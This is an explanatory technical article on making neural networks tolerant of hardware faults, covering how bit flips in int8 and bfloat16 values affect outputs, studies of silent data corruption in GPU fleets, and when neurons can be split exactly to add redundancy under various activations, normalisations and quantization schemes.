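# Fault tolerance in neural networks through redundant or split neurons

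## Neurons, number formats and hardware faults

A neural network is a program that uses many small arithmetic units, called neurons, to turn a list of input numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a list of output numbers, such as a score for each thing the photograph might show. Fault tolerance is a computing system's ability to keep giving correct results when some of its hardware malfunctions. Engineers usually achieve it with spare hardware, such as a second and third processor or extra bits in memory. Neural networks allow another approach because many different networks can compute the same function. Engineers can replace one neuron, weight or value with several parts whose combined output equals the original, and the extra parts can help detect or repair errors.

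### The arithmetic of a neuron

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs x₁, …, xₙ by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during inference, when the trained network is used. A common activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

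A layer is a group of neurons that share the same inputs, each with its own weights, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A computer handles a whole layer as one matrix multiplication. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites a range of 43% to 97% for the share of running time that these multiplications take in large language models (LLMs). In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, one set of weights slides across the picture and produces an output channel. The channel corresponds to a neuron, and one wrong weight affects it at every position.

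A neuron might have the weights 52, −30 and 4, a bias of 5, and a ReLU activation. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the sum is 52 − 60 + 12 + 5 = 9, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the output is 9.

### Int8 and the weight of a bit

Many networks run with weights and activations in int8, a format that uses eight bits for a whole number from −128 to 127. Its bits follow two's complement, the standard scheme for signed integers. From right to left the first seven bits have the place values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and the leftmost, the sign bit, counts as −128. The weight 52 is therefore 00110100, or 32 + 16 + 4. A single flipped bit does very different things to the neuron above, depending on where it falls:

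| Flipped bit | Stored bits | Weight | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 00110100 | 52 | 9 |
| lowest (1) | 00110101 | 53 | 10 |
| highest magnitude bit (64) | 01110100 | 116 | 73 |
| sign bit (−128) | 10110100 | −76 | 0 |

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derived the general case. Suppose every bit of every B-bit integer weight flips independently with a small probability p. The expected squared error in the weighted sum is then close to

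p · (4ᴮ − 1)/3 · (x₁² + … + xₙ²).

For int8 the middle factor is 21,845, the sum of the squared place values. The sign bit contributes 16,384 and the next bit 4,096, so the top two bits account for almost 94% of the expected squared error. In this model, a method that catches errors only in those two bits would catch most of the damage. Real faults are less regular, and Bacellar and colleagues warn that stuck memory cells and burst errors can affect many bits together.

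Floating-point formats, which dominate the training of large models, fail differently. A bfloat16 number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale and seven mantissa bits that set its digits. According to *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), flipping exponent bit j, counting from zero, from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ, as long as the result stays finite, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. For j = 5, that factor is about four billion. In int8, a single flip changes a weight by at most 128 units, though as the table shows, that is enough to silence a neuron.

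### Faults, errors and what becomes of them

A fault is a defect or disturbance in hardware, and an error is the wrong value it produces. When a memory fault changes a stored weight, every later calculation that uses the weight is affected until something overwrites it. A computation fault, which occurs in an adder, a multiplier or the circuit that schedules their work, leaves the stored numbers intact but produces a wrong result.

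Faults also differ in how long they last. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, describe transient faults as momentary upsets, often from cosmic radiation or particle strikes. A transient fault that leaves the hardware undamaged is usually called a soft error. Permanent faults come from manufacturing defects that escaped testing, from weak structures that fail early in use, or from wear. The simplest is the stuck-at fault, which holds a bit or a wire at 0 or 1 whatever the input. An intermittent fault is a lasting defect that causes errors only occasionally, for example at a certain voltage or temperature, or with certain data. Intermittent faults can be very hard to detect. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and only one run went wrong.

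Many errors are masked, meaning that they never reach the output. With inputs 1, 3 and 3, the example neuron's sum is −21. A flip in the lowest bit of the first weight changes the sum to −20, but ReLU turns both values into zero. Detection means establishing that an error has occurred, and correction means replacing the wrong value with the right one, or one close enough. A system that can only detect errors may still recover by repeating the calculation, but a stuck-at fault is likely to give the same wrong answer again on the same circuit. An error that is not masked, detected or corrected causes silent data corruption, which is a wrong output with no alarm.

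Three standard protections recur in work on fault tolerance. Triple modular redundancy (TMR) runs three copies of a computation and takes the majority answer. This takes about three times the work, but with only two copies a disagreement would not show which one was wrong. An error-correcting code (ECC) stores a few extra bits with each word of memory, calculated from the data, so that a later mismatch shows which bit changed. The most common kind corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two, but it does not protect against errors that arise during computation. A checksum is an extra sum that must agree with the results it summarises. For a matrix product AB, the row sums of the product must equal A times the row sums of B. Using checksums in matrix arithmetic is called algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), and its weak point is rounding. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026)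 reports that rounding error swamps a checksum over results in bfloat16.

### Silent data corruption in AI hardware

Tyagi and colleagues cite two figures, now some years old, that first drew wide attention to silent corruption. Google's December 2023 report on its Gemini models estimated one such event every week or two of training. In July 2024, Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs to silent corruption. Meta's figure includes only corruption that stopped the job, and more recent work suggests that most silent corruption does not stop the job.

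The best evidence for that comes from ByteDance, where Lei and colleagues built a checker that runs alongside training. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents had caused a visible training failure. Every incident was reproducible on the GPU concerned, which suggests lasting defects rather than cosmic rays. Of eight faulty machines the team examined closely, seven had faults in execution. The eighth had a memory fault that flipped one bit of a stored value, and ECC, which is designed to catch such errors, did not detect it.

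Testing GPUs before deployment is not enough. In *SDCs in the Wild*, a companion study of 23 defective GPUs from the same company, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that such tests caught only a quarter of the cases, while 40% appeared around a year into service. Synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices, and ECC error counts were unrelated to the corruption. This evidence comes from only one company's fleet, but *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) also lists silent corruption among the failures that Meta had to resolve on its AMD training chips.

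In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU at the level of its logic gates, placed single stuck-at faults in it and ran 63 small test programs, which took over three million simulator hours. About 25,000 combinations of program and fault ended in silent corruption, producing some 600 million wrong values in total. Just over half of those values were zero. Infinities and the error code NaN ("not a number"), which software often looks for, made up 1.01%. The rest were ordinary-looking numbers with flipped bits, and fewer than 40% of these had a single flipped bit. Studies of ordinary processors had put the single-bit share at 72% to 98%.

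The proportions count wrong values, not faults, so a defect in a control circuit, which often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the chip's compute blocks, weighs far more than a defect in one multiplier. The zeros are also partly due to the test set-up, because the output memory started at zero and a fault that cancels an operation leaves it unchanged. Even so, the results are evidence against relying on any protection that assumes a fault flips one bit in one isolated value. Wrong values tended to recur at regular intervals in memory because neighbouring calculations share circuits.

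Researchers study what such errors do to a model by corrupting values on purpose, a method called fault injection. Tyagi and colleagues took error patterns from simulated faults in Nvidia's H100 GPU and replayed them in 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 language models, with one faulty GPU among sixteen. Depending on the number format, 57% to 76% of the runs ended within 1% of the normal perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but some ended far above it. With 16-bit floating point (FP16) and a fault that struck at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but the worst 5% of runs reached at least 192.4.

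The failures took four forms. In some runs the training loss jumped and recovered, and in others it jumped and kept getting worse. Some runs settled at a poor result with no warning sign. In the last group the loss looked normal, but the weights drifted steadily away from those of a healthy run, and the models did measurably worse on language tests afterwards. Outcomes also depended a good deal on the number format. For the smaller model, 41.9% of runs in 8-bit floating point crashed, compared with 16.7% in FP16, but only 0.5% finished with degraded quality, compared with 11.0% in FP16. Tyagi and colleagues rank the 8-bit format as the most resilient, which is fair only if a crash is considered less harmful than degraded quality.

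Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults at a lower level, in the matrix-multiply instructions of a single GPU. They flipped each bit position in turn while training a small LLaMA-type model, and only exponent bits had a measurable effect on the final loss. They then flipped sensitive exponent bits while training models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The faults raised evaluation loss after 10,000 steps from 3.50 to 3.61, from 3.25 to 3.37 and from 3.26 to 3.34, respectively, equivalent to losing about 3,000 to 4,000 steps of progress. These were stress tests, with faults far more frequent than in production.

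In their gate-level study, Tung and colleagues found that bit flips are rarer in the higher bits of a number and rarest in the exponent. The common flips are therefore mostly harmless, because the dangerous ones are in the high bits. This is encouraging for methods that protect only the most significant bits, but the study's integer results were 32 bits wide, so its exact rates may not hold for int8.

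### Why size alone does not protect a network

In two studies, having more neurons did not make language models more resilient to faults. In experiments by Tyagi and colleagues, the larger GPT-2 model had more silently degraded runs in FP16 than the smaller one (13.8% against 11.0%). Altenbernd and colleagues cite an inference study by Sun and colleagues that also found no gain in resilience from making language models bigger. Tyagi and colleagues accept that training can tolerate an occasional bad update, because the process is already noisy and many good updates dilute the bad one, but they do not extend this argument to a defect that recurs step after step.

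The neuron equation suggests why. A weighted sum adds every product to the total, so a product that is wrong by 1,000 shifts the total by 1,000, however many of the other products are correct. A trained network may well contain a lot of redundancy, but ordinary training gives no reason for it to lie where it would cancel a particular hardware error, so designers have to arrange that deliberately.

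The weight 52 from the example can be split into two weights of 26 on the same input x. The neuron's output doesn't change, because 26x + 26x = 52x. If a fault then flips the sign bit of one half, 00011010 becomes 10011010, or −102, and the total weight falls to −76, just as it did without the split. Splitting alone doesn't repair the fault, but it makes the fault detectable because the halves no longer match. Equal halves of an int8 value always lie between −64 and 63, so the −102 must be wrong, and copying the other half over it restores the total to 52. A flip in the lowest bit would leave 27 and 26. These also differ, but there is no way to tell which is wrong, and leaving the fault uncorrected would change the total by only 1. Odd weights can't be split into equal whole numbers, and some activation functions don't allow an entire neuron to be split.

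## When a neuron can be split without changing the network

A weight of 52 can be split into two weights of 26 with any activation function, because the neuron adds the two products before it applies the function. Splitting a whole neuron is more complicated because each part applies the activation function to its own sum, and the outputs combine only in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, there are two basic ways to make these outputs add up to the original neuron's contribution, and one of them works only with certain activation functions.

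### Outgoing and incoming splits

Let z be the neuron's weighted sum, including the bias, and let f be its activation function, so that its output is f(z). Each neuron that receives this output multiplies it by a weight v and adds the result to its own sum. Splitting the neuron doesn't change any later neuron's output if the parts' contributions to each receiving neuron still add up to v·f(z).

An outgoing split makes k full copies of the neuron, each with the original incoming weights and bias. It then divides every outgoing weight v into shares a₁v, …, aₖv, where a₁ + … + aₖ = 1. Each copy outputs f(z), so the total contribution is

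a₁v·f(z) + … + aₖv·f(z) = (a₁ + … + aₖ)·v·f(z) = v·f(z).

This calculation doesn't depend on f, so an outgoing split works for any activation function. In *Net2Net*, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) gave each of k copies 1/k of the outgoing weight. In *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used shares of a and 1 − a for any real number a. For example, shares of 2 and −1 preserve the function, but they are a bad choice for fault tolerance because an error in the first copy would count twice.

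An incoming split scales the other side of the neuron. Part i has the original incoming weights and bias multiplied by a positive share aᵢ, and every part keeps the original outgoing weights. The shares again sum to 1. The weighted sum in part i is now aᵢz, so the total contribution is

v·[f(a₁z) + … + f(aₖz)].

If f is positively homogeneous, meaning that f(cz) = c·f(z) for every c > 0, each term becomes aᵢ·f(z) and the total is still v·f(z). With other activation functions, the total usually differs from v·f(z).

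Suppose a ReLU neuron has incoming weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 1. For the inputs 3 and 1, its weighted sum is 6 − 1 + 1 = 6, so it outputs 6. If the neuron is split into two equal parts, each has weights 1 and −0.5 and a bias of 0.5. Each part outputs 3, for the same total of 6. If the bias were not halved, each part would output 3.5, for a total of 7.

The half-scale parts no longer add up to the original neuron if ReLU is replaced with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The original neuron outputs 0.998, but each half-scale part outputs 0.953, so together they give about 1.905, nearly twice the right answer. An outgoing split of the same sigmoid neuron is exact, because both copies output 0.998 and the next layer gives each half the weight.

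Engineers can also scale both sides at once. If part i has its incoming weights and bias multiplied by sᵢ and its outgoing weights by tᵢ, a positively homogeneous activation gives a total of (s₁t₁ + … + sₖtₖ)·v·f(z). The split is exact whenever the products sᵢtᵢ sum to 1. This general rule is a direct calculation, not a result taken from a paper, but it includes a published case. Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem*, multiply both sides of part i by the same factor cᵢ, with the squares of the factors summing to 1. For the ReLU neuron above, with an outgoing weight of 4, the options compare as follows:

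| Split | Outputs of the parts | Outgoing weights | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| outgoing, equal shares | 6, 6 | 2, 2 | 12 + 12 = 24 |
| outgoing, shares 2 and −1 | 6, 6 | 8, −4 | 48 − 24 = 24 |
| incoming, equal shares | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 12 + 12 = 24 |
| incoming, shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 3, 1.8, 1.2 | 4, 4, 4 | 12 + 7.2 + 4.8 = 24 |
| both sides, factors 0.6 and 0.8 | 3.6, 4.8 | 2.4, 3.2 | 8.64 + 15.36 = 24 |

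An outgoing split shrinks the weights after the neuron and leaves its output at full size, whereas an incoming split shrinks both its output and the weights before it. In *Improving Neural Network Quantization without Retraining using Outlier Channel Splitting*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019) halved unusually large values in a similar way to narrow the overall range.

### Which activation functions allow an incoming split

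If an activation function f is continuous, incoming splits work for every choice of shares if and only if f is positively homogeneous. Any two positive numbers p and q are shares of their sum, so an exact split requires f(p) + f(q) = f(p + q). By a textbook result on additive functions, the only continuous functions with this property on the positive numbers are straight lines through zero. The same argument applies to the negative numbers, possibly with a different slope, so the graph of f must consist of two straight rays that meet at the origin. ReLU has such a graph, and so does leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. The sigmoid does not, because its value at 0 is 0.5, and any function with f(0) different from 0 is ruled out.

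Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, asked a more general question: which scalings before an activation function have an equivalent scaling after it? For ReLU and leaky ReLU, any positive factor does. For the sigmoid, only the factor 1 does, so rescaling is impossible. With f(z) = z², a factor c before the function becomes c² after it, so rescaling is possible, but a plain incoming split changes the output. Two half-scale copies of a neuron with an input sum of 6 give 9 + 9 = 18 instead of 36, so the outgoing weights would have to double to compensate.

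GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU and was common in earlier language models. It multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Godfrey and colleagues prove that GELU allows no rescaling either, but note that it is close to ReLU when z is far from zero. For normally distributed inputs, they found that the mismatch grows with the scaling factor, by about 0.127 per unit for large factors.

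If a GELU neuron is split equally in two, the half-scale parts output z·Φ(z/2) in total, whereas the original output z·Φ(z). At z = 6 the shortfall is only 0.008. At z = 1 the parts give 0.69 instead of 0.84, and the largest shortfall, about 0.27, occurs near z = 2 and z = −2. Normalised networks keep many of their sums within a few units of zero, so an incoming split of a GELU neuron is an approximation that engineers would have to test on the actual network.

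Using more parts makes the approximation worse. With k equal parts, the total is z·Φ(z/k), which approaches z/2 as k grows. The curve flattens into a straight line, and a neuron that should output 6 ends up outputting about 3. An outgoing split avoids these problems, so it is the safe choice for GELU.

### Convolution channels and skip connections

In a convolutional network, the unit to split is an output channel. An outgoing split copies all the channel's weights and divides the next layer's weights on that channel. Chen and colleagues make the copying decision once per channel so that all positions in the image stay consistent. They treat a bias as one more weight on a constant input of 1, so the proof doesn't change. An incoming split with ReLU also works position by position.

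Splitting a single weight in this way requires copying everything else in the channel. Zhao and colleagues note that the extra channel needs its own two-dimensional map of outputs and its own copy of every filter connected to it. In a fully connected layer, splitting a neuron with n incoming and m outgoing weights adds n + m + 1 stored numbers. Doubling the number of neurons in two adjacent layers makes the weight matrix between them four times as large.

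Pooling layers, which shrink the image between convolutions, do not prevent splitting. Average pooling is linear. Max pooling takes the largest value in a small window of one channel, so multiplying the channel by a positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor.

Skip connections add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, channel by channel, so the two must stay aligned. Godfrey and colleagues show that layers joined in this way need the same rescaling. The simplest solution is to split only channels that begin and end inside a block and leave those that carry the skip connection alone, as Wang, Su and colleagues (2023) do in *LEMON* for ResNet, a widely used image network. Chen and colleagues point out that if a network instead joins the outputs of two layers end to end, the next layer's weights must match the new positions of the copied channels.

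### Batch and layer normalisation

Batch normalisation, common in image networks, adjusts each channel using four numbers that are fixed during inference. These are a mean m and a standard deviation s from the training data, and a learned scale g and offset h. The layer turns z into g(z − m)/s + h before the activation function.

For an outgoing split, the copied channel needs the same four numbers as the original. Chen and colleagues warn that a copy with the weights of one channel and the scale of another would match neither. Wang and colleagues confirm that the copies stay exact through batch normalisation because it calculates its statistics separately for each channel.

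An incoming split into two equal parts has to halve g and h and leave the incoming weights and bias unchanged. Suppose that m = 2, s = 2, g = 1 and h = 0, so a sum of 6 becomes (6 − 2)/2 = 2. Halving g and h makes each part output 1, which keeps the total at 2. Halving only the incoming weights and bias makes each part output (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5, for a total of 1.

With fixed statistics, normalisation is a multiplication and an addition, so engineers can also fold it into the preceding layer and then halve the folded weights and bias. These rules for incoming splits follow directly from the batch-normalisation formula. They apply only to inference, because if the software measured m and s afresh on a halved channel, normalisation would cancel the halving and each part would output the full 2.

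Folding is routine in related work. *SplitQuant* (Song and Lin, 2025) recommends it before applying its own method, which divides a layer's weights into low, middle and high groups. Each group becomes a separate layer, with zeros in place of the other weights, and the network adds the three outputs before the activation function. This is exact for any activation function, for the same reason as the split of 52 into 26 and 26. But it produces no second copy of any product, so there is nothing to compare when a fault occurs.

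Layer normalisation is harder to preserve because it combines the outputs of different neurons. For each input, it subtracts the mean of all the outputs in a layer and divides by their standard deviation. A layer with outputs 0 and 6 has mean 3 and standard deviation 3, so the normalised values are −1 and 1. If an engineer copies only the second neuron, the outputs are 0, 6 and 6, which normalise to about −1.41, 0.71 and 0.71, so the uncopied neuron's value changes too. Copying both neurons gives 0, 0, 6 and 6, whose mean and standard deviation are still 3. Outgoing splits are therefore exact across layer normalisation if every neuron in the layer has the same number of copies.

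Wang and colleagues found a correction for layers that grow by some other amount, such as from 512 units to 768. They fill the extra places with the average of the existing outputs instead of copies. In the small example, the outputs become 0, 6 and 3. The mean is still 3, but the standard deviation falls to √6, so the layer's learned scale must be multiplied by √(2/3) to restore −1 and 1. The filler unit's output becomes zero. This preserves the function exactly but does little for fault tolerance, because the filler isn't a spare copy of any one neuron.

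Halving values before layer normalisation doesn't work. If all the parts in a layer are half-scale, the standard deviation halves too, and the parts leave the normalisation at full size. (The cancellation is slightly inexact because software adds a small constant to avoid division by zero.) The next layer would then have to halve its weights, just as in an outgoing split. The same is true of RMS normalisation, used in the Llama models, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

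### Gated layers and attention heads in language models

Modern language models are built from transformer blocks, in which an attention layer combines information from different words and a feed-forward layer then processes each word separately. The feed-forward layer projects the data to a wider hidden layer and then back to its original width. Neurons in that hidden layer are convenient to split because the width is restored before the next normalisation, so splitting them doesn't affect it.

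Most current models use a gated version. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely adopted is SwiGLU, which appears in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the same inputs, u on the linear or "up" branch and g on the gate branch. It outputs u·SiLU(g), where SiLU(g) is g times the sigmoid of g. SiLU is not positively homogeneous, so an incoming split seems impossible at first.

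It is possible if the split affects only the linear branch. The output is proportional to u, so two parts with half-scale u and a full-scale gate give

(u/2)·SiLU(g) + (u/2)·SiLU(g) = u·SiLU(g).

With u = 4 and g = 2, the original unit outputs 7.05. If it is split into two parts and only the linear branch is halved, each part outputs about 3.52, and the unrounded outputs sum to the original value. Halving only the gate gives a total of 5.85, and halving both gives 2.92. *Prox* is about skipping unneeded hidden units, but it supplies the SwiGLU formula, and the split follows from that formula by direct calculation. The split extends to k parts and to unequal shares, and it works for any function on the gate. Each part still needs a full-scale copy of the gate weights, so only the linear branch's incoming weights become smaller.

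In a gated layer, an outgoing split copies both branches and divides the weights of the projection that follows. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) widen gated layers this way in *SPARKLING*, matching changes to the up and gate projections with changes to the down projection. An attention head uses queries and keys to decide how much weight each word gets, then averages the words' values with those weights. *SPARKLING* treats attention similarly, pairing the projection that produces a head's values with the output projection. Wang and colleagues copy the whole head and divide its outgoing weights. A direct calculation shows that scaling only the values would also be exact, because the head's output is proportional to them, while scaling the queries or keys would change the averaging weights.

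### From faster training to redundancy

None of these transformations was originally developed to protect against hardware faults. Chen and colleagues developed Net2Net because training a large image classifier could take weeks, and researchers usually trained each new design from scratch. Their method set up a wider network to compute the same function as a trained narrower one, then continued training from there. They trained a reduced version of an image network called Inception, with 30% of the usual weights in most layers, and then widened it to standard size. The widened network learned faster than the baselines and reached the same final accuracy as one trained from random weights.

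Researchers still use the idea for much larger models. With LEMON, Wang and colleagues cut the computation needed to train vision transformers by 56.7% compared with starting from scratch. Yu and colleagues widened language models halfway through training and saved up to 35%. In *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) copied the hidden feed-forward units of Gemma3-1B, a small language model, and halved their outgoing weights. They then trained only the new weights on new tasks, to keep the model from losing old abilities. Doubling every feed-forward layer meant training new weights equal to about 60% of the original parameter count.

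Two copies of a neuron with equal outgoing weights receive identical updates during training, so they never learn to do different things. Chen and colleagues address this by adding a little noise to the copies, which means the split only approximately preserves the network's function. Wang and colleagues divide the outgoing weights unequally, which preserves the function exactly at the start but gives the copies different updates. For fault tolerance, however, the relationship between the copies must stay known so that a checker can compare them. It is therefore sensible to finish training before splitting neurons.

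The 2025 embedding result suggests an exception. Zhang, Zhang and Luo split a neuron using the same factor on the incoming and outgoing weights. They show that the parts keep their proportions during further training under idealised conditions, where the network is positively homogeneous and training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. The theorem covers fully connected networks without biases and leaves convolutional networks open. The exclusion of biases matters only for training, because a split still preserves the output if the bias is scaled along with the weights.

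Ordinary training can also produce near-copies. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 400 hidden neurons on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, starting from small weights. When progress stalled, the neurons' incoming weights had lined up in 58 groups. They replaced each group with a single neuron and briefly trained the smaller network, whose predictions then matched the larger one's on about 98.5% of 10,000 test images. This result, from one small network partway through training, shows that redundancy can arise unplanned, but an engineer who wants to compare two neurons can't count on finding a matching pair.

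### Why an exact split corrects nothing by itself

The proofs of preservation assume that every part works. Suppose that a fault makes the output of one part wrong by e. After an incoming split, the next layer still multiplies this error by the full outgoing weight v, so the damage is v·e, the same as for the original neuron. After an equal outgoing split into two copies, the damage falls to v·e/2, but either copy can fail. If each copy fails as often as the original did, errors are half as large but twice as frequent, so the average damage is unchanged. At the same failure rate, an incoming split into two parts would double the average damage, unless the smaller values in each part also limit how large e can be.

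Losing one part of a split neuron is less harmful than losing the whole neuron. If one half of the example ReLU neuron is stuck at zero, the output falls from 6 to 3 instead of to 0. The output is still wrong, and the sum alone doesn't show that half of it is missing.

Using the extra part requires a rule for comparing or combining the outputs. Full copies should give equal outputs, and the parts of an incoming split should give outputs in the ratio of their shares. Some errors cause no mismatch, because a wrong value from an earlier layer reaches both parts, and a faulty multiplier that handles both copies may give the same wrong product twice. The 2023 neuron-splitting method combines the two halves with an AND operation, while older schemes replicate whole groups of hidden units and use the sum to keep one bad unit from changing the answer.

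## Smaller value ranges and the effect of rounding

Splitting a neuron makes some of the numbers associated with it smaller. In a format with a fixed number of bits, smaller numbers leave part of the range unused, which engineers can use to detect errors or store values more precisely. But int8 holds only whole numbers, so two stored halves don't always add up to the original, and a mathematically exact split can slightly change the network.

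### What shrinks, and how far a flipped bit then reaches

An int8 network stores a real value as an integer code and a scale, which is the real value of one unit of the code. Many values usually share one scale. After a split, engineers can keep the old scale, so that a half-size value gets a half-size code, or refit it, which halves the scale and lets the codes use the full int8 range again.

Suppose a ReLU neuron has one input of 1, an incoming weight of 80, no bias and an outgoing weight of 40, all with a scale of 1. It outputs 80 and contributes 3,200 to the next layer's sum. The table shows the values in each part after the neuron is split equally in two, and how much that sum changes if the bit worth 64 units flips in one stored number.

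| Split | Incoming weight, activation, outgoing weight | Shift from a flip in the incoming weight | Shift from a flip in the activation | Shift from a flip in the outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80, 80, 40 | 2,560 | 2,560 | 5,120 |
| outgoing, old scale | 80, 80, 20 | 1,280 | 1,280 | 5,120 |
| outgoing, refitted scale | 80, 80, 20 | 1,280 | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| incoming, old scale | 40, 40, 40 | 2,560 | 2,560 | 2,560 |
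| incoming, refitted scale | 40, 40, 40 | 1,280 | 1,280 | 2,560 |

A bit flip shifts the output in proportion to the rounding unit and to whatever the network later multiplies the number by. With a refitted scale, both splits halve the shift from every flip. With the old scale, an outgoing split does not reduce the shift from flips in the outgoing weights, and an incoming split does not reduce the shift from flips in the incoming weights or the activation.

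The split network also has twice as many of these weights, and so twice as many bits that can flip. Bacellar and colleagues show that the expected squared error from flipped weight bits grows with the square of the scale. Halving the scale therefore cuts the error from each part to a quarter of the original neuron's, so the two parts together have half the original expected squared error. If the scale stays the same, the expected squared error doubles. An incoming split that keeps the old scale therefore makes the neuron more vulnerable to faults in its own weights, unless something uses the range that the split frees.

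### A spare bit or a finer scale

*Enhancing Fault Resilience of QNNs by Selective Neuron Splitting* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) uses an equal incoming split, keeps the old scale, and states that the top magnitude bit of each part's output should then always be 0. This is true for a ReLU neuron, whose outputs are non-negative, but not for negative numbers in two's complement. For example, −40 is 11011000, which has a 1 in that position. For any code from −64 to 63, the top magnitude bit must equal the sign bit.

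Checking this rule catches any single flip in the top two bits, where flips cause most of the expected squared error from random flips. For a signed value, a mismatch doesn't show which bit is wrong, but after ReLU both must be 0, so the hardware can reset them.

Rounding and saturation can both set the top magnitude bit of a split neuron's output when there is no fault. Half of 127 is 63.5, which may round up to 64, or 01000000. Saturation is a bigger problem. An int8 layer normally replaces any output above 127 with 127, so a neuron whose sum is 200 outputs 127. After the split, each part's sum is 100, which fits in the format and sets the top magnitude bit. The designer has to limit each part's output to 63 for the check to work.

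The spare bit can also hold part of an error-correcting code. *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (2019) reports that most weights in trained 8-bit image networks already lie between −64 and 63, without any splitting. If at least seven of eight neighbouring weights are in this range, they provide seven spare bits. A standard code can use these to protect the other 57 bits and correct any single flip among all 64, including flips in the low bits. An incoming split at the old scale would bring nearly all of a neuron's weights into this range.

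*SPINE* (2026) gives some evidence that unused bits help networks tolerate faults. It profiled small networks on microcontrollers as flipped weight bits accumulated, and found that packing quantized weights tightly in memory made the networks less resilient because it removed padding bits. It also traced most silent corruption to low-order bits, which a check on the top two bits would miss.

Refitting the scale to the smaller range uses the freed codes for precision. *ICQuant* (2025) reports that in the language models it studied, the largest 5% of weights take up about half of the value range. Storing them separately halves the range of each group, so two bits per weight give about the same resolution as three did before. The freed codes then can't be used to signal errors, because the refitted weights again use every code from −128 to 127.

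Splitting a large weight mainly improves the precision of the smaller weights that share its scale. For example, if one weight of 12.7 shares a scale with many weights below 6.35, they must all use a step of 0.1. Splitting the large weight allows a step of 0.05. If a neuron has its own scale, however, halving all its incoming weights and refitting the scale also halves the step, so codes such as 52, −30 and 4 stay the same. This involves no rounding, but it doesn't save any bits or make any weight more precise.

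### Why two halves may not add up

Keeping the old scale means halving whole numbers, and the halves of odd numbers need rounding. Zhao and colleagues use the rule Q(x) = ⌊x + ½⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. A weight of 3 splits into two halves of 1.5, which both round to 2, for a total of 4. A rule that rounded 1.5 down would give a total of 2. Either way the two errors add up, so the largest possible rounding error doubles from 0.5 to 1.

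Rounding can change the output when a neuron is split. For example, a small neuron with weights 52, −30 and 4 and a bias of 5 outputs 9 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. If it is split into two equal parts, the weights halve exactly to 26, −15 and 2, but the bias becomes 2.5, which rounds to 3 in both parts. Each part then outputs 5, so the total is 10 instead of 9.

Zhao and colleagues solve the problem by moving the halves slightly apart before rounding. Their quantization-aware split replaces w with (w − 0.5)/2 and (w + 0.5)/2. These still add up to w, and their rounded values always add up to Q(w). The proof needs one case of Hermite's identity:

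⌊x⌋ + ⌊x + ½⌋ = ⌊2x⌋.

To see why this is true, write x as a whole number n plus a fraction. If the fraction is below ½, both terms on the left equal n, and 2x lies between 2n and 2n + 1. If the fraction is ½ or more, the second term is n + 1, and ⌊2x⌋ is 2n + 1. Now apply the rounding rule to the two halves:

Q((w − 0.5)/2) = ⌊w/2 + ¼⌋

Q((w + 0.5)/2) = ⌊w/2 + ¾⌋

With x = w/2 + ¼, these are the two terms on the left of the identity, so they sum to ⌊2x⌋ = ⌊w + ½⌋ = Q(w).

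| w | Q(w) | Plain halves after rounding | Total | Quantization-aware halves after rounding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2, 2 | 4 | 2, 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2, 2 | 4 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| 2.6 | 3 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| −3 | −3 | −1, −1 | −2 | −2, −1 | −3 |

Zhao and colleagues compared the quantization-aware split with plain halving on ResNet-20, a small image network, using the CIFAR-10 set of labelled photographs. With 3-bit weights and about 20% more channels (an expansion ratio of 0.2), accuracy was 76.5% with the quantization-aware split and 52.8% with plain halving. With 4-bit weights, it was 89.1% and 86.8%. With five or six bits, accuracy hardly differed, because one quantization step is then a small part of the range.

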